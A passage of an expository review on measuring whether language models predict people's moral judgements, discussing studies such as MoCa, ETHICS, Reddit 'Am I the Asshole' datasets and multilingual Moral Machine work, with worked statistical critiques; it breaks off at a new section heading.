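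$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|S_1|}\sum_{k\in S_1}y_k-\frac{1}{|S_0|}\sum_{k\in S_0}y_k .$$

The Moral Machine's figure of 0.49 for sparing the young is one such effect. The evaluator calculates $\Delta$ once from people's answers and once from the model's, then compares the two.

A model can correctly predict how much a feature changes people's approval and still get the level of approval wrong. If pushing lowers people's approval from 60 to 40 per cent and a model's forecast from 90 to 70, both fall by 20 points, but the model wrongly predicts that most people would approve of the version with the push. Averaging across stories can also hide a feature's large effects in individual stories. If the feature raises approval by 30 points in one story and lowers it by 30 in another, its average effect is zero.

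MoCa calculated effects for five features of the moral stories. People generally find harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means to the good outcome, but no model had a clear preference. People are also less accepting of harm by personal force, and only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared this tendency. When the act would also save the agent's own life, people leaned towards approving, while those two models leaned towards disapproving. MoCa also asked GPT-4 to explain ten of the moral judgements on which it differed from people, to check whether it had misread the stories. It got the facts of the story right in all ten.

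The formula doesn't fully isolate each feature's effect, because the stories came from four different papers and some features appeared together more often than others. If the stories with personal force also have worse outcomes, for example, a difference in averages will reflect both. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing eight versions of each scenario with GPT-4's help. In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which will temporarily deprive residents of it. The versions differ in whether that loss is a means or a side effect, whether it would happen anyway, and whether Noor renovates the park or fails to stop a colleague from doing so.

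One hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated how permissible the conduct was in the same ten scenarios. People and both models gave lower ratings when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. GPT-4 had shown no clear preference between means and side effect in MoCa, and the balanced design here may explain the different result. But the harms were all mild, GPT-4 had written much of the text, and the means versions contain the words "as a means to", a cue that most real dilemmas lack.

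Sauter and Schirmer measured shifts of the same kind in their newer models. They rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the good consequences of breaking the rule, to describe the victims' suffering vividly, or to replace strangers with family or friends. People shifted towards breaking the rule by 12.2 points when the victims were family or friends, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid, and 8.3 when the consequences were spelled out. For most of the models, spelling out the consequences had the largest effect. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also didn't predict whether its shifts resembled theirs. Of the models in the table above, OpenHermes had the lowest agreement, but its shifts tracked people's most closely for two of the three rewrites.

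The averages are more trustworthy than those comparisons between individual dilemmas. Each participant saw one of four versions of a dilemma, which leaves about 33 people per version. When opinion is evenly divided, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, as large as the average shift. Even perfect predictions of the population's true shifts could correlate only weakly with shifts measured this noisily. Testing individual dilemmas requires several hundred people per version.

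### The same verdict on different grounds

Most evaluations compare only people's and models' verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published from 2020 to 2025 on evaluating models' ethical competence, and found that the field focuses mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) also asked people and models for the reasons for their verdicts.

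Their 500 items come from ETHICS, a large dataset of short moral scenarios from 2021, with 100 from each of its five parts:

- In commonsense morality, the question is whether an act is morally wrong.
- In deontology, it is whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable.
- In justice, it is whether somebody's expectation of how others should treat them is reasonable.
- In utilitarianism, it is which of two situations is better.
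- In virtue ethics, it is whether a person's behaviour shows a given trait.

The researchers kept only items whose answers depend on a moral consideration, because many in the original dataset can be answered by checking whether a sentence is plausible. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. The models answered the same questions with their own verdicts.

Among leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the annotators' majority on 88.9 per cent of the items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7 and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3. These scores are much higher than MoCa's, mostly because the task is easier. Each item has two possible answers and no "ambiguous" label, and the annotators usually agreed. A good overall score can also hide performance near chance on one type of item. Gemma 12B, a smaller open model, matched the majority on 78.5 per cent of all items and 91 per cent of the commonsense ones,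 but on only 50.5 per cent of the utilitarian ones.

The annotators' agreement with each other was 88.1 per cent, which makes the leading models look exactly as good as a person. But this figure compares one annotator with another, while the models' figures compare a model with a majority. The two can be put on the same footing. If a share $u$ of the items is unanimous, all three pairs of annotators agree on those items and one pair in three agrees on the rest, so

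$$u+\frac{1-u}{3}=0.881,\qquad u\approx 0.82 .$$

An annotator matches the majority on every unanimous item and, on average, on two-thirds of the others, for an overall agreement rate of $0.82+0.18\times\tfrac23\approx 0.94$. By this measure, the models were about 5 points behind a typical annotator, though the annotator has an advantage because her own vote counts toward the majority.

Machidon and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which suggests the opposite. Kappa is $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The leading models scored about 0.85, and the annotators scored 0.755 on a version of kappa for several raters. But these figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.2 for the models and 0.51 for the annotators, possibly because the researchers pooled the labels of all five tasks in one calculation but not the other.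 If Claude's kappa were calculated with the annotators' chance agreement, it would be about 0.77, close to the annotators' 0.755.

The models and annotators differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. One deontology item pairs the question "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" with the excuse "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, since the driver of a stolen car still has to pay the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the deontology items, the annotators' most common classification was "irrelevant", at 37.9 per cent, whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. Models also cited broken promises much less often than people did.

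Here too, a model's agreement with people should be compared with people's agreement with each other. On the commonsense items, annotators and models could each choose several moral principles, and the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both had chosen by the number either had chosen. The average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. So people differ widely in their reasons even when they agree on the verdict, and the models differed from people only a little more than people differed from each other. The leading models overlapped much more with one another, at 0.69.

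A forecast that most people would reject the toll-booth excuse is correct if most people do reject it, whatever reason the model would give. The reason matters when an evaluator wants to rely on the model's forecasts in new cases, because two reasons that lead to the same verdict in every tested case may lead to different verdicts elsewhere.

Suppose that people condemn broken promises, but a model predicts condemnation only when someone gets hurt. If every test story involves a broken promise that hurts somebody, the model scores 100 per cent. In a new story, a woman promises her dying father that she will keep his letters, then burns them after the funeral. Nobody is hurt, so the model wrongly predicts that most people would accept what she did. If 30 per cent of the new cases involve broken promises that hurt nobody, the model's accuracy falls to 70 per cent, and the evaluator could not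 have predicted this from the original test.

One justice item may show a real disagreement between the models and people. A man says he deserves good advertising from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, but the leading models did not. Machidon and colleagues suggest that people saw a fair return for a good deal, while the models applied a standard closer to formal entitlement.

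The reasons a model writes down are only a rough guide to where its forecasts will fail, because they may not be what produced its verdict. Another item gives "I walked him yesterday" as an excuse for not walking the dog today. The annotators rejected it as irrelevant. Several models also rejected it, but gave the odd reason that it was morally wrong. A more direct test is to write pairs of cases that differ in a single ground, such as the burnt letters with and without the promise, and ask the model how most people would judge each one. People have to judge both versions too, because an evaluator may guess wrong about which ground affects their judgment.

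## Checking contested dilemmas and different populations

Suppose a test has 100 dilemmas, and people largely agree on 80 of them and are divided on the other 20. A model that correctly predicts the majority view on 78 of the 80 and 8 of the 20 scores 86 per cent overall. But it is right on only 40 per cent of the divided cases, where a forecast would be most useful, and that is no better than guessing.

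To check how well a model predicts judgments on contested dilemmas, an evaluator can group the dilemmas by the size of the human majority. For each group, the evaluator can report the number of dilemmas, how many majorities the model predicted correctly, how far its predicted proportions were from people's answers, and how a prediction of an even split would have scored.

A majority of about 70 per cent is a reasonable place for one boundary. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study of people's verdicts on 135 everyday dilemmas, found that when the majority is larger than about 70 per cent, it is usually also the more certain side. Closer to an even split, either side can be more certain.

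Sorting dilemmas and scoring the model with the same human answers causes a subtler problem. If 70 per cent of a population approves of an act, there is about a 13 per cent chance that fewer than 60 per cent of 32 random respondents will. The evaluator would then label a fairly clear case "divided" and count an accurate forecast of 70 per cent as too high. With enough respondents, the evaluator can use half of them to sort the dilemmas and the other half to score the model.

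### How error grows as agreement falls

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) broke down their results by how much people agreed. They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum for personal conflicts. For each post, they kept the replies that judged the poster either at fault or not at fault.

Models may have seen such posts in training, and they tend to side with whoever is telling the story. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each post as a neutral account. They asked it three times whether each retelling resembled the forum's content, and kept only the 7.2 per cent that it never recognised. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 each. In a check with 100 people, readers of the retellings and readers of the originals gave the same answers about the main facts 86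 to 92 per cent of the time.

On the original posts, the models' verdicts were close to people's when over 90 per cent of commenters supported the poster, but much further away when over 90 per cent condemned them. On the retold versions, the models' verdicts were almost equally far from people's in both cases. An evaluator who uses first-person stories should therefore score cases where most people blame the narrator separately from the rest.

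Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The main prompt told the model to act as an impartial moral evaluator and decide whether the behaviour was acceptable. This asks for the model's own view, not a prediction of how people would judge. The results therefore show a gap between models' verdicts and people's, but they do not directly show that models fail to predict people's verdicts.

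The error for each dilemma is the difference between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of the model's replies that did. It averaged 25 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini. For the Claude models, the main text gives an average of about 28 points, but the appendix gives 29 to 33. Rotating the question among all the models had the lowest average error, at 22 points. Giving the models an age and gender drawn from the forum's users led to slightly larger errors than asking the GPT models without these details.

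An average of 25 points is hard to interpret without baselines. Let $p$ be the share of people on the larger side. A model that gives the majority's verdict every time is off by $1-p$, and one that splits its verdicts evenly is off by $p-\tfrac12$. The five bands in this dataset contain almost the same number of dilemmas, so if the dilemmas are spread evenly within each band, the errors in percentage points are:

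| People on the larger side | Always the majority's verdict | Always an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 45 | 5 |
| 60–70% | 35 | 15 |
| 70–80% | 25 | 25 |
| 80–90% | 15 | 35 |
| 90–100% | 5 | 45 |
| Average | 25 | 25 |

A model that could identify the majority verdict on every dilemma and a model with no information about people's verdicts would both score 25, the same as GPT-4o-mini. Their results differ only when broken down by how much people agreed. Russo and colleagues found that the models came close to people's answers when agreement was high, but the GPT models were off by about 34 points on the most divided dilemmas. This pattern is much closer to the first column than the second. On those divided dilemmas, even the best models often gave nearly the same verdict every time.

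So the rising error is partly what one would expect from a model that knows which side is larger and keeps saying so. On a majority question, that behaviour would be correct. The paper doesn't report how often the models' usual verdict matched the majority's, but its figures allow a rough estimate. At temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same reply every time, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 34 points. Siding with the minority adds $2p-1$ to the error, which averages 0.5 over these dilemmas. If the model sided with the majority on a share $a$ of them, whatever the level of agreement, then

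$$0.25+0.5\,(1-a)=0.34,\qquad a=0.82 .$$

The true share is probably lower, because mistakes are more likely on divided dilemmas, where each one adds less to the error.

The published paper reports that 63 per cent of the comments found the poster at fault and 27 per cent did not. An earlier version (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) gives the same percentages the other way round, which fits better with other data from this forum. The discrepancy is unresolved, and an evaluator needs to know which version is right because that determines which fixed answer is the stronger baseline. The earlier version also reports that the models' single verdict on divided cases was usually "acceptable", a detail missing from the published one.

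### Fewer reasons, and a way to vary them

People and models also explained their verdicts, and the researchers sorted the values in those explanations into 60 categories. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the top ten made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions and only 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Models cited some values less often than people did, including inclusivity, convenience and communication.

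Some of this gap is to be expected, because the human explanations came from many writers and the models' from ten programs. But the gap may still explain why a model's verdicts vary so little. In one of the paper's examples, someone can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but has two children. A reader who puts the children first will excuse a refusal, while one who thinks family should seize a rare opportunity will condemn it. A model that appeals to autonomy in nearly every case will tend to keep reaching the same verdict.

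The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, directly varies the values the model uses. For each topic, such as family or money, the researchers estimated how often people invoke each of the 60 values. For each reply, they drew a new random set of weights from that distribution and told the model to judge the dilemma by those weights, which don't indicate which verdict people reached.

This method reduced the average error from 22 points, for the rotating group of models, to 8. On 300 new dilemmas, the error fell from 24 points to 11. The second result is the better guide, because the main test used exactly the best-performing level of a setting that controls how much the values vary by topic. Other levels gave errors of 11.6 to 18.2 points. Extra randomness can't explain the improvement, because it would have reduced the error on divided dilemmas but increased it on the others, as the table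 above shows.

For the most divided dilemmas, the reported error fell from 31 points to 5, which looks too good. With 32 independent replies, even a model whose chance of answering "acceptable" equalled the human share would be off by about 7 points on average on an evenly split case. The figure makes sense if the researchers pooled several runs, but the paper doesn't mention pooling.

The method also needs a large collection of people's explanations from the same community. The researchers did not compare it with asking the model for the percentage of people who would call the behaviour acceptable. That would take far less work, and stated proportions did much better than repeated sampling on the family-values survey discussed earlier.

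### Whose verdict a forum records

*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 10,826 posts from the same forum, written between October 2022 and March 2023. Seven models received the unedited posts and the forum's definitions of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. The models had to choose a verdict and explain it, so this study also compares verdicts rather than testing how well models predict people's judgments.

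| | Poster not at fault (other party is) | Poster at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76.4% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 gave each verdict about as often as Reddit did, but the two often disagreed on particular posts. Its agreement with Reddit was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no other model scored higher. Given how often each verdict occurred, a score of 0.34 means that GPT-4 matched Reddit on roughly 74 per cent of posts, slightly less than a program that always answered "not at fault" would have.

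GPT-4 was much more consistent with itself, scoring 0.85 across repeated runs, and Claude Haiku scored 0.89. These models are old, but the gap illustrates why an evaluator shouldn't assume a consistent answer is accurate. Mistral's results may partly reflect the forum's vocabulary. Mistral's responses often discussed whether "asshole" was a fair word for anyone involved, while the forum's users use it to mean that someone is at fault.

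The seven models were more informative together than individually. When more of them found a poster not at fault, a larger share of commenters did too, on average. Disagreement between models could give an evaluator without survey data a quick sign that people may also be divided, but it doesn't measure how divided they are.

The Reddit verdict in this study is the one given in the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes), rather than the result of a majority vote. Readers may upvote a comment because it is funny or was posted early, and the top comment's verdict can differ from the verdict in most of the others. Suppose 55 of 100 commenters blame the poster, but readers split their upvotes among these similar comments and give one witty defence of the poster the highest score. The official verdict would be "not at fault".

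Readers also hear only one side, and people who feel wronged are more likely to post than people who know they behaved badly. Sachdeva and van Nuenen add that Reddit users are mostly young and male and tend to be well educated and liberal or libertarian, and they assume that this forum's users are similar. Russo and colleagues count every commenter's verdict, which gives a distribution of responses, but only among people who chose to comment. A question about the majority view that is graded against either dataset should therefore refer to the forum instead of "most people".

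### Shared, exaggerated and reversed preferences

The human answers from the Moral Machine cover far more countries, but people had to choose whom the car would spare. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) gave similar dilemmas to 52 models released up to late 2024. Each model chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" in 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios, again making its own choice rather than predicting what most people would choose.

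The researchers calculated the same effects as the original Moral Machine study. A negative number means that the preference runs the other way.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o versions | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 | −0.4 |
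| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

(The paper's human figure for women over men is 0.1 in most places and 0.3 in one.)

Most models, like most people, chose to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but many models did so more often than people did. When the choice was between humans and pets, people spared the humans about 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so over 95 per cent of the time. When it was between women and men, people spared the women about 55 per cent of the time and GPT-4 about 70 per cent.

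An exaggeration like this needn't harm a forecast of the majority, because 55 and 70 per cent are both majorities, but it does make the model's choices a poor estimate of how many people hold each view. A reversal is more serious, because a model that projected its reversed preferences onto the public would tend to get the majority wrong. For example, people slightly favoured fit characters over less fit ones, while GPT-4 and the Claude models in the table favoured the less fit. Age is an intermediate case, since most GPT-4o versions favoured the young, but much less than people did (0.2 against 0.5).

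Larger open models were generally closer to people's judgments, but newer versions often were not. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 was the closest overall, and the newer GPT-4o and o1 models were mostly further away. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

### Changing the language or naming a country

A close match with pooled answers doesn't show which humans the model resembles, the question in the title of *Which Humans?* by Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023). Researchers have tried to answer such questions by translating the prompt and by naming a country in it. Translation shows whether a model's answer depends on the language of the question, while naming a country makes the question about the people who live there, whatever language it is written in.

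Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated 460 Moral Machine cases into 107 languages, changing nothing else, and had 19 models complete a sentence about whom the car should save. They measured the distance between models' and people's preferences on six features, where 0 is a perfect match and about 2.45 is the maximum. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 and 3.1 families, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a difference of about 25 points on each feature.

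GPT-4o-mini was the furthest from people, mainly because its preferences were close to all or nothing. In Sauter and Schirmer's study, it had matched people's three-way labels more often than the other models compared. The two studies used different dilemmas and scores, so neither result shows that the model matches human judgement well or badly in general.

The models' preferences changed with the language. Llama 3.1 70B, which matched people most closely overall, valued animals' lives more in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino than in the others. But its match with people wasn't systematically worse in less widely spoken languages. The distance between its preferences and people's was 0.58 in both English and Icelandic, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Most of the other models also showed no clear relation between this distance and the number of speakers.

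Some of the variation between languages may come from machine translation or sensitivity to wording. Jin and colleagues gave two Llama models five paraphrases of each case, and the models made the same choice on at least four of the five in about 76 per cent of cases. A difference between two languages should therefore be larger than the difference between two paraphrases in one language before anyone attributes it to culture.

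It is also unclear whose opinions a model's answers in a given language should match. Jin and colleagues matched languages to countries by numbers of speakers, so they compared a single set of Spanish answers with people in both Spain and Mexico. If those populations disagree, one set of answers can't match both. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) instead matched each language to the countries where it is official, and told the model that it *was* a self-driving car. Neither study specified whose answers the model should predict, so a mismatch with a country is weak evidence that the model can't predict what people there think.

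*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a better human reference for part of its study. The current revision tests 13 open models, including some from 2026, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of its four datasets, UniMoral, contains dilemmas that speakers of each language judged in that language. The models reasoned in the same language about whether an act was permissible, and the researchers graded their verdicts against the majority label.

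The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model is right when it gives a label with the share of that label's cases it finds. The models scored 0.75 in English, between 0.57 and 0.63 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation can't explain English's lead here, because each dilemma was presented in its original language. Prompting in the annotators' own language gave no advantage on a dataset labelled by Chinese annotators, where Russian prompts scored highest, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

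The size of the gaps is harder to interpret. UniMoral's answers come from different people in each language, so some languages may have more divided cases or less balanced labels. The Hindi score is also suspiciously low for a question with two answers. If both answers were equally common, a program that always gave the same one would score 0.33. The models may have misunderstood the Hindi prompts or favoured one answer, rather than applied foreign moral standards.

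The reasons varied less by language than the verdicts did. In its explanations, Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the highest average score, reasoned most often from consequences in every language except Hindi, where it reasoned most often from duties. Another model classified most of these explanations, and an expert checked a sample of 40. Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes models' judgements but doesn't reliably make them reflect the values of its speakers.

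Asking about a named country comes much closer to asking what most people think. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) treats the norms a model infers for a culture as descriptions, and warns against using them to prescribe ethics. Early results were poor. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) found that older models rated most topics as acceptable in most countries, although the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys show wide disagreement. Most correlations between the models' scores and the surveys were negative, and the results depended heavily on the choice of moral words.

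*LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (2024) proposes comparing how much moral scores vary across countries in the models' answers and in surveys. It also proposes testing whether the models group countries as the surveys do. Neither check depends on getting each country's exact score right, so an evaluator could use both to find out whether a model's answers reflect a disagreement between two populations, even if its scores for both are too high.

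More recent evidence also suggests that a model's own verdicts can differ from its account of a country's norms. Farid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ramezani and Xu that found this discrepancy across 75 countries, with larger limitations for non-Western countries.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of language from the effect of naming a country. To do that, an evaluator would vary both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives these estimates of the share of people who would approve of pushing the man off the footbridge:

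| Language of the prompt | "People in the United States" | "People in Japan" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 55% | 40% |
| Japanese | 45% | 30% |

Naming Japan instead of the United States lowers the estimate by 15 points in both English and Japanese. Survey data from the two countries can show whether that difference is accurate. Switching from English to Japanese lowers the estimate by 10 points for both countries. At least one estimate for each country must be wrong, because a country's opinion doesn't depend on the language of the question. If the prompt named no country, a difference between languages would be easier to justify, since "most people" in a Japanese question could reasonably mean most people in Japan.

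### The missing test

A search of preprints posted since December 2025 found no study that asks current models how most people would judge contested moral dilemmas and compares their answers with people's actual judgments. A single search could easily have missed such a study, particularly one published only in a journal or on a company's website.

Two studies from 2026 come close to checking contested dilemmas. Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate how a sample of Americans would rate 144 moral scenarios, but people's ratings of most of them were fairly close together. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* asked what people would do rather than how they would judge the dilemma. The paper acknowledges that whistleblowing on a crime carries clear expectations about what is right, which may be why different models answered so consistently. It also notes that small changes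 to other dilemmas can shift people's average preferences.

An evaluator could build a better test from the yes-or-no answers that Bago and colleagues have already published for 45 countries. The test would use the trolley cases on which each country was divided and ask current models for both the majority verdict and the percentages. Asking the models for their own verdicts too would show whether they predict people's answers any better than they would by repeating those verdicts. Because these trolley cases may be in the models' training text, the test should also include new dilemmas that people have judged since the models' training ended.

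## Judging how far training text can show what people think

Training text is a model's main source of information about how people would judge a dilemma that no survey has covered. A person's opinion has to get through several steps before it can affect the model's answer:

1. She writes something that other people can read.
2. She chooses to write about this subject, and says what she really thinks.
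3. A developer includes her words in the training text.
4. Pretraining leaves some trace of them in the model.
5. Post-training makes the model more or less likely to express that opinion.
6. The prompt asks a question to which the opinion is relevant.

Each step can make an opinion look more or less common than it is.

### Who writes, and what they leave out

Many people never state their moral views in public writing, and those who do, such as Reddit's users, are not a random sample. Even among people who write a lot, how often they mention something is a poor guide to how common it is, a problem researchers call reporting bias. Writers tend to skip what everyone takes for granted and write about what is unusual or upsetting, so newspapers report murders far more often than uneventful walks home. Similarly, people who find it monstrous to pull the lever in the trolley problem may write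 about it more than people who think it is obviously fine.

Dilemma B, with its 58 to 42 split in favour of "permissible", shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the people who object post about it three times as often as the people who approve. For every 58 posts by approvers, there are then 3 × 42 = 126 by objectors, and the share of posts calling the act permissible is

$$\frac{58}{58+126}\approx 0.32 .$$

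A model that had learned the proportions in these posts perfectly, and used them as an estimate of the proportions of people, would forecast the wrong majority. But a population in which 32 per cent approve and everyone posts equally often would produce the same mix of posts, so nobody could tell from the posts which population wrote them.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of people who approve, $s$ the share of posts that approve, and $r$ the number of posts an objector writes for each post by an approver. Then

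$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The posts reveal only $s$, and for any $p$ between 0 and 1 some value of $r$ fits:

| People who call the act permissible | How often objectors post, compared with approvers | Posts that call it permissible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About a quarter as often | 32% |
| 32% | Equally often | 32% |
| 58% | Three times as often | 32% |
| 80% | Nearly nine times as often | 32% |

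Collecting a million more posts would measure the 32 per cent more precisely, but it would not rule out any row of the table.

A survey can help show how much more often objectors post than people who approve. If a random sample shows that 58 per cent of people approve, the evaluator can compare this with the share of posts that approve and work out that objectors post three times as often. The evaluator can then try the same correction on a similar dilemma that no survey has covered. If 20 per cent of the posts about this second dilemma approve, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, so about 43 per cent of people approve. This assumes that objectors post three times as often about the second dilemma too. If they post five times as often, about 56 per cent of people approve, which is a majority.

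A model can also learn about opinion from text that describes it, such as news reports of polls or remarks about what everyone in a town thinks. It might correctly state that 58 per cent of people approve of an action even if most posts about it express disapproval. But the reliable information in that case comes from a survey, so it isn't available for a dilemma that nobody has surveyed.

### Evidence that text carries information about opinion

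Unrepresentative text can still be informative. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) started with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words and was originally trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They trained separate versions for CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and National Public Radio, each on one week of that outlet's coronavirus articles. They then compared the versions with national surveys from the spring of 2020 that had recorded where respondents got their news.

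The model could only fill in missing words, so the researchers rewrote each survey question as a sentence with a blank. One sentence said that closing most businesses was ___ to deal with the outbreak, and the model gave probabilities for "necessary" and "unnecessary". They added up the probabilities of synonyms and divided the total by the original BERT's probability for the word, so that the score reflected what training on the news had added.

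These scores correlated at 0.458 with the share of each outlet's audience that chose each answer. The correlation was 0.274 for the original BERT and 0.237 for a much simpler program that learned word sequences from the same news. The method was sensitive to details such as grouping synonyms, without which its correlation fell to 0.190. The scores were more informative for audiences that followed the news closely, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, race and sex.

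So the choice of text matters, and it contains some real information about opinion, but a correlation of 0.458 is only moderate. Like the correction for posting rates, turning the scores into percentages required survey data. Chu and colleagues had to fit an equation to actual survey answers, and the resulting predictions still had an error of 22 to 24 percentage points.

The study also avoids the problem that only some people post, because it used what people *read*. Its success therefore isn't evidence that the opinions people write online are representative. It doesn't show that the news changed anyone's mind either, since people often choose an outlet whose views they already share.

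In a second test, on consumer confidence, the correlation was 0.104 across 22 questions asked every month for two years. It varied a lot with the type of question. It was 0.376 for how the national economy had changed, 0.264 for the economy's future, 0.129 for people's own financial future, and apparently −0.265 for how their own financial situation had changed. (The paper omits the minus sign, but the interval around the figure runs from −0.380 to −0.141.) National news contains a lot about the economy and very little about individual readers' finances.

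Chu and colleagues did not test moral dilemmas. If the pattern also holds for dilemmas, training text should be a better guide to what people think about assisted dying, which they debate in public, than to how they would judge a private quarrel over who looks after a parent.

The date of the text matters too. When versions of the model were trained on successive weeks of the New York Times, the predicted share of its readers who considered the virus a minor threat fell from about 45 per cent in late January 2020 to about 25 per cent a few months later. Surveys from that period showed a similar decline, which a model whose training text ended in January would have missed.

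### What post-training changes

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of how post-training affects the opinions in a model's answers, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its models are long out of date. The researchers put 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The main test used own-view questions, with no mention of other people. The researchers took each model's response distribution from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters.

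They measured agreement between a model and a group of people as

$$1-\frac{D}{N-1},$$

averaged over the questions. $N$ is the number of options, and $D$ is the earth mover's distance, counted in steps along the scale. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Four of the models had been through pretraining only, and five had further training on examples or ratings from people. These are the scores for one OpenAI model of each kind:

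| Group of Americans | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (trained with human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

On a four-option question, the change for moderates means answers would have to move about 0.89 of a step instead of 0.62.

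People often cite the study for finding that human feedback made models more liberal. This is right about which groups the models resembled most, but text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less closely than davinci did. Its agreement fell least with liberals and people on high incomes. Agreement seems to have fallen overall mainly because the model typically gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to a single option. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, which no group of real Democrats would match. Its answers were close to the most common views among liberals and moderates, but much further from the spread of views within those groups. A model like this might do reasonably well if asked what most liberals think, but very badly if its answers were treated as a sample of liberals.

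OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled groups similar to the mostly young, college-educated people OpenAI had hired to rate an earlier model's output. The researchers don't claim that this proves a connection, because OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the models that had only been pretrained, so feedback training does not always cause the shift.

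Other gaps probably arose before post-training, because all nine models, including those with none, were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. The most likely explanation is that these groups write less of the text that developers collect. But people don't always say what they think in surveys either. Santurkar and colleagues note that the Pew panel has had problems with social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

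The researchers also tried persona prompting on 500 contentious questions. They described the group to the model in three ways and kept whichever worked best for each question. Even with this generous rule, agreement improved only modestly, and the models still matched some groups better than others.

Later research has found similar problems in newer models. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a lean towards liberal views is among the most common findings, across several models and countries. In one study it describes, voters simulated by GPT-3.5 favoured the Greens and the Left more than real voters did in the 2017 German election.

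Models' answers have also remained less varied than people's. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) summarises a working paper by Dalloul and Pfeifer that compared five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with surveys of expected inflation. The models' average was within a percentage point of people's. But 44 to 70 per cent of people gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one, and almost none of the models' answers were that far off.

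In these studies, the models answered as if they were respondents. On the family-values survey, this method did much worse than asking the model to state what proportion of people would give each answer. A better prompt can therefore recover some of what a model has learned about disagreement, but not the views of people who never wrote anything, unless the training text includes someone else's account of them.

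### The dispute over memorised scenarios

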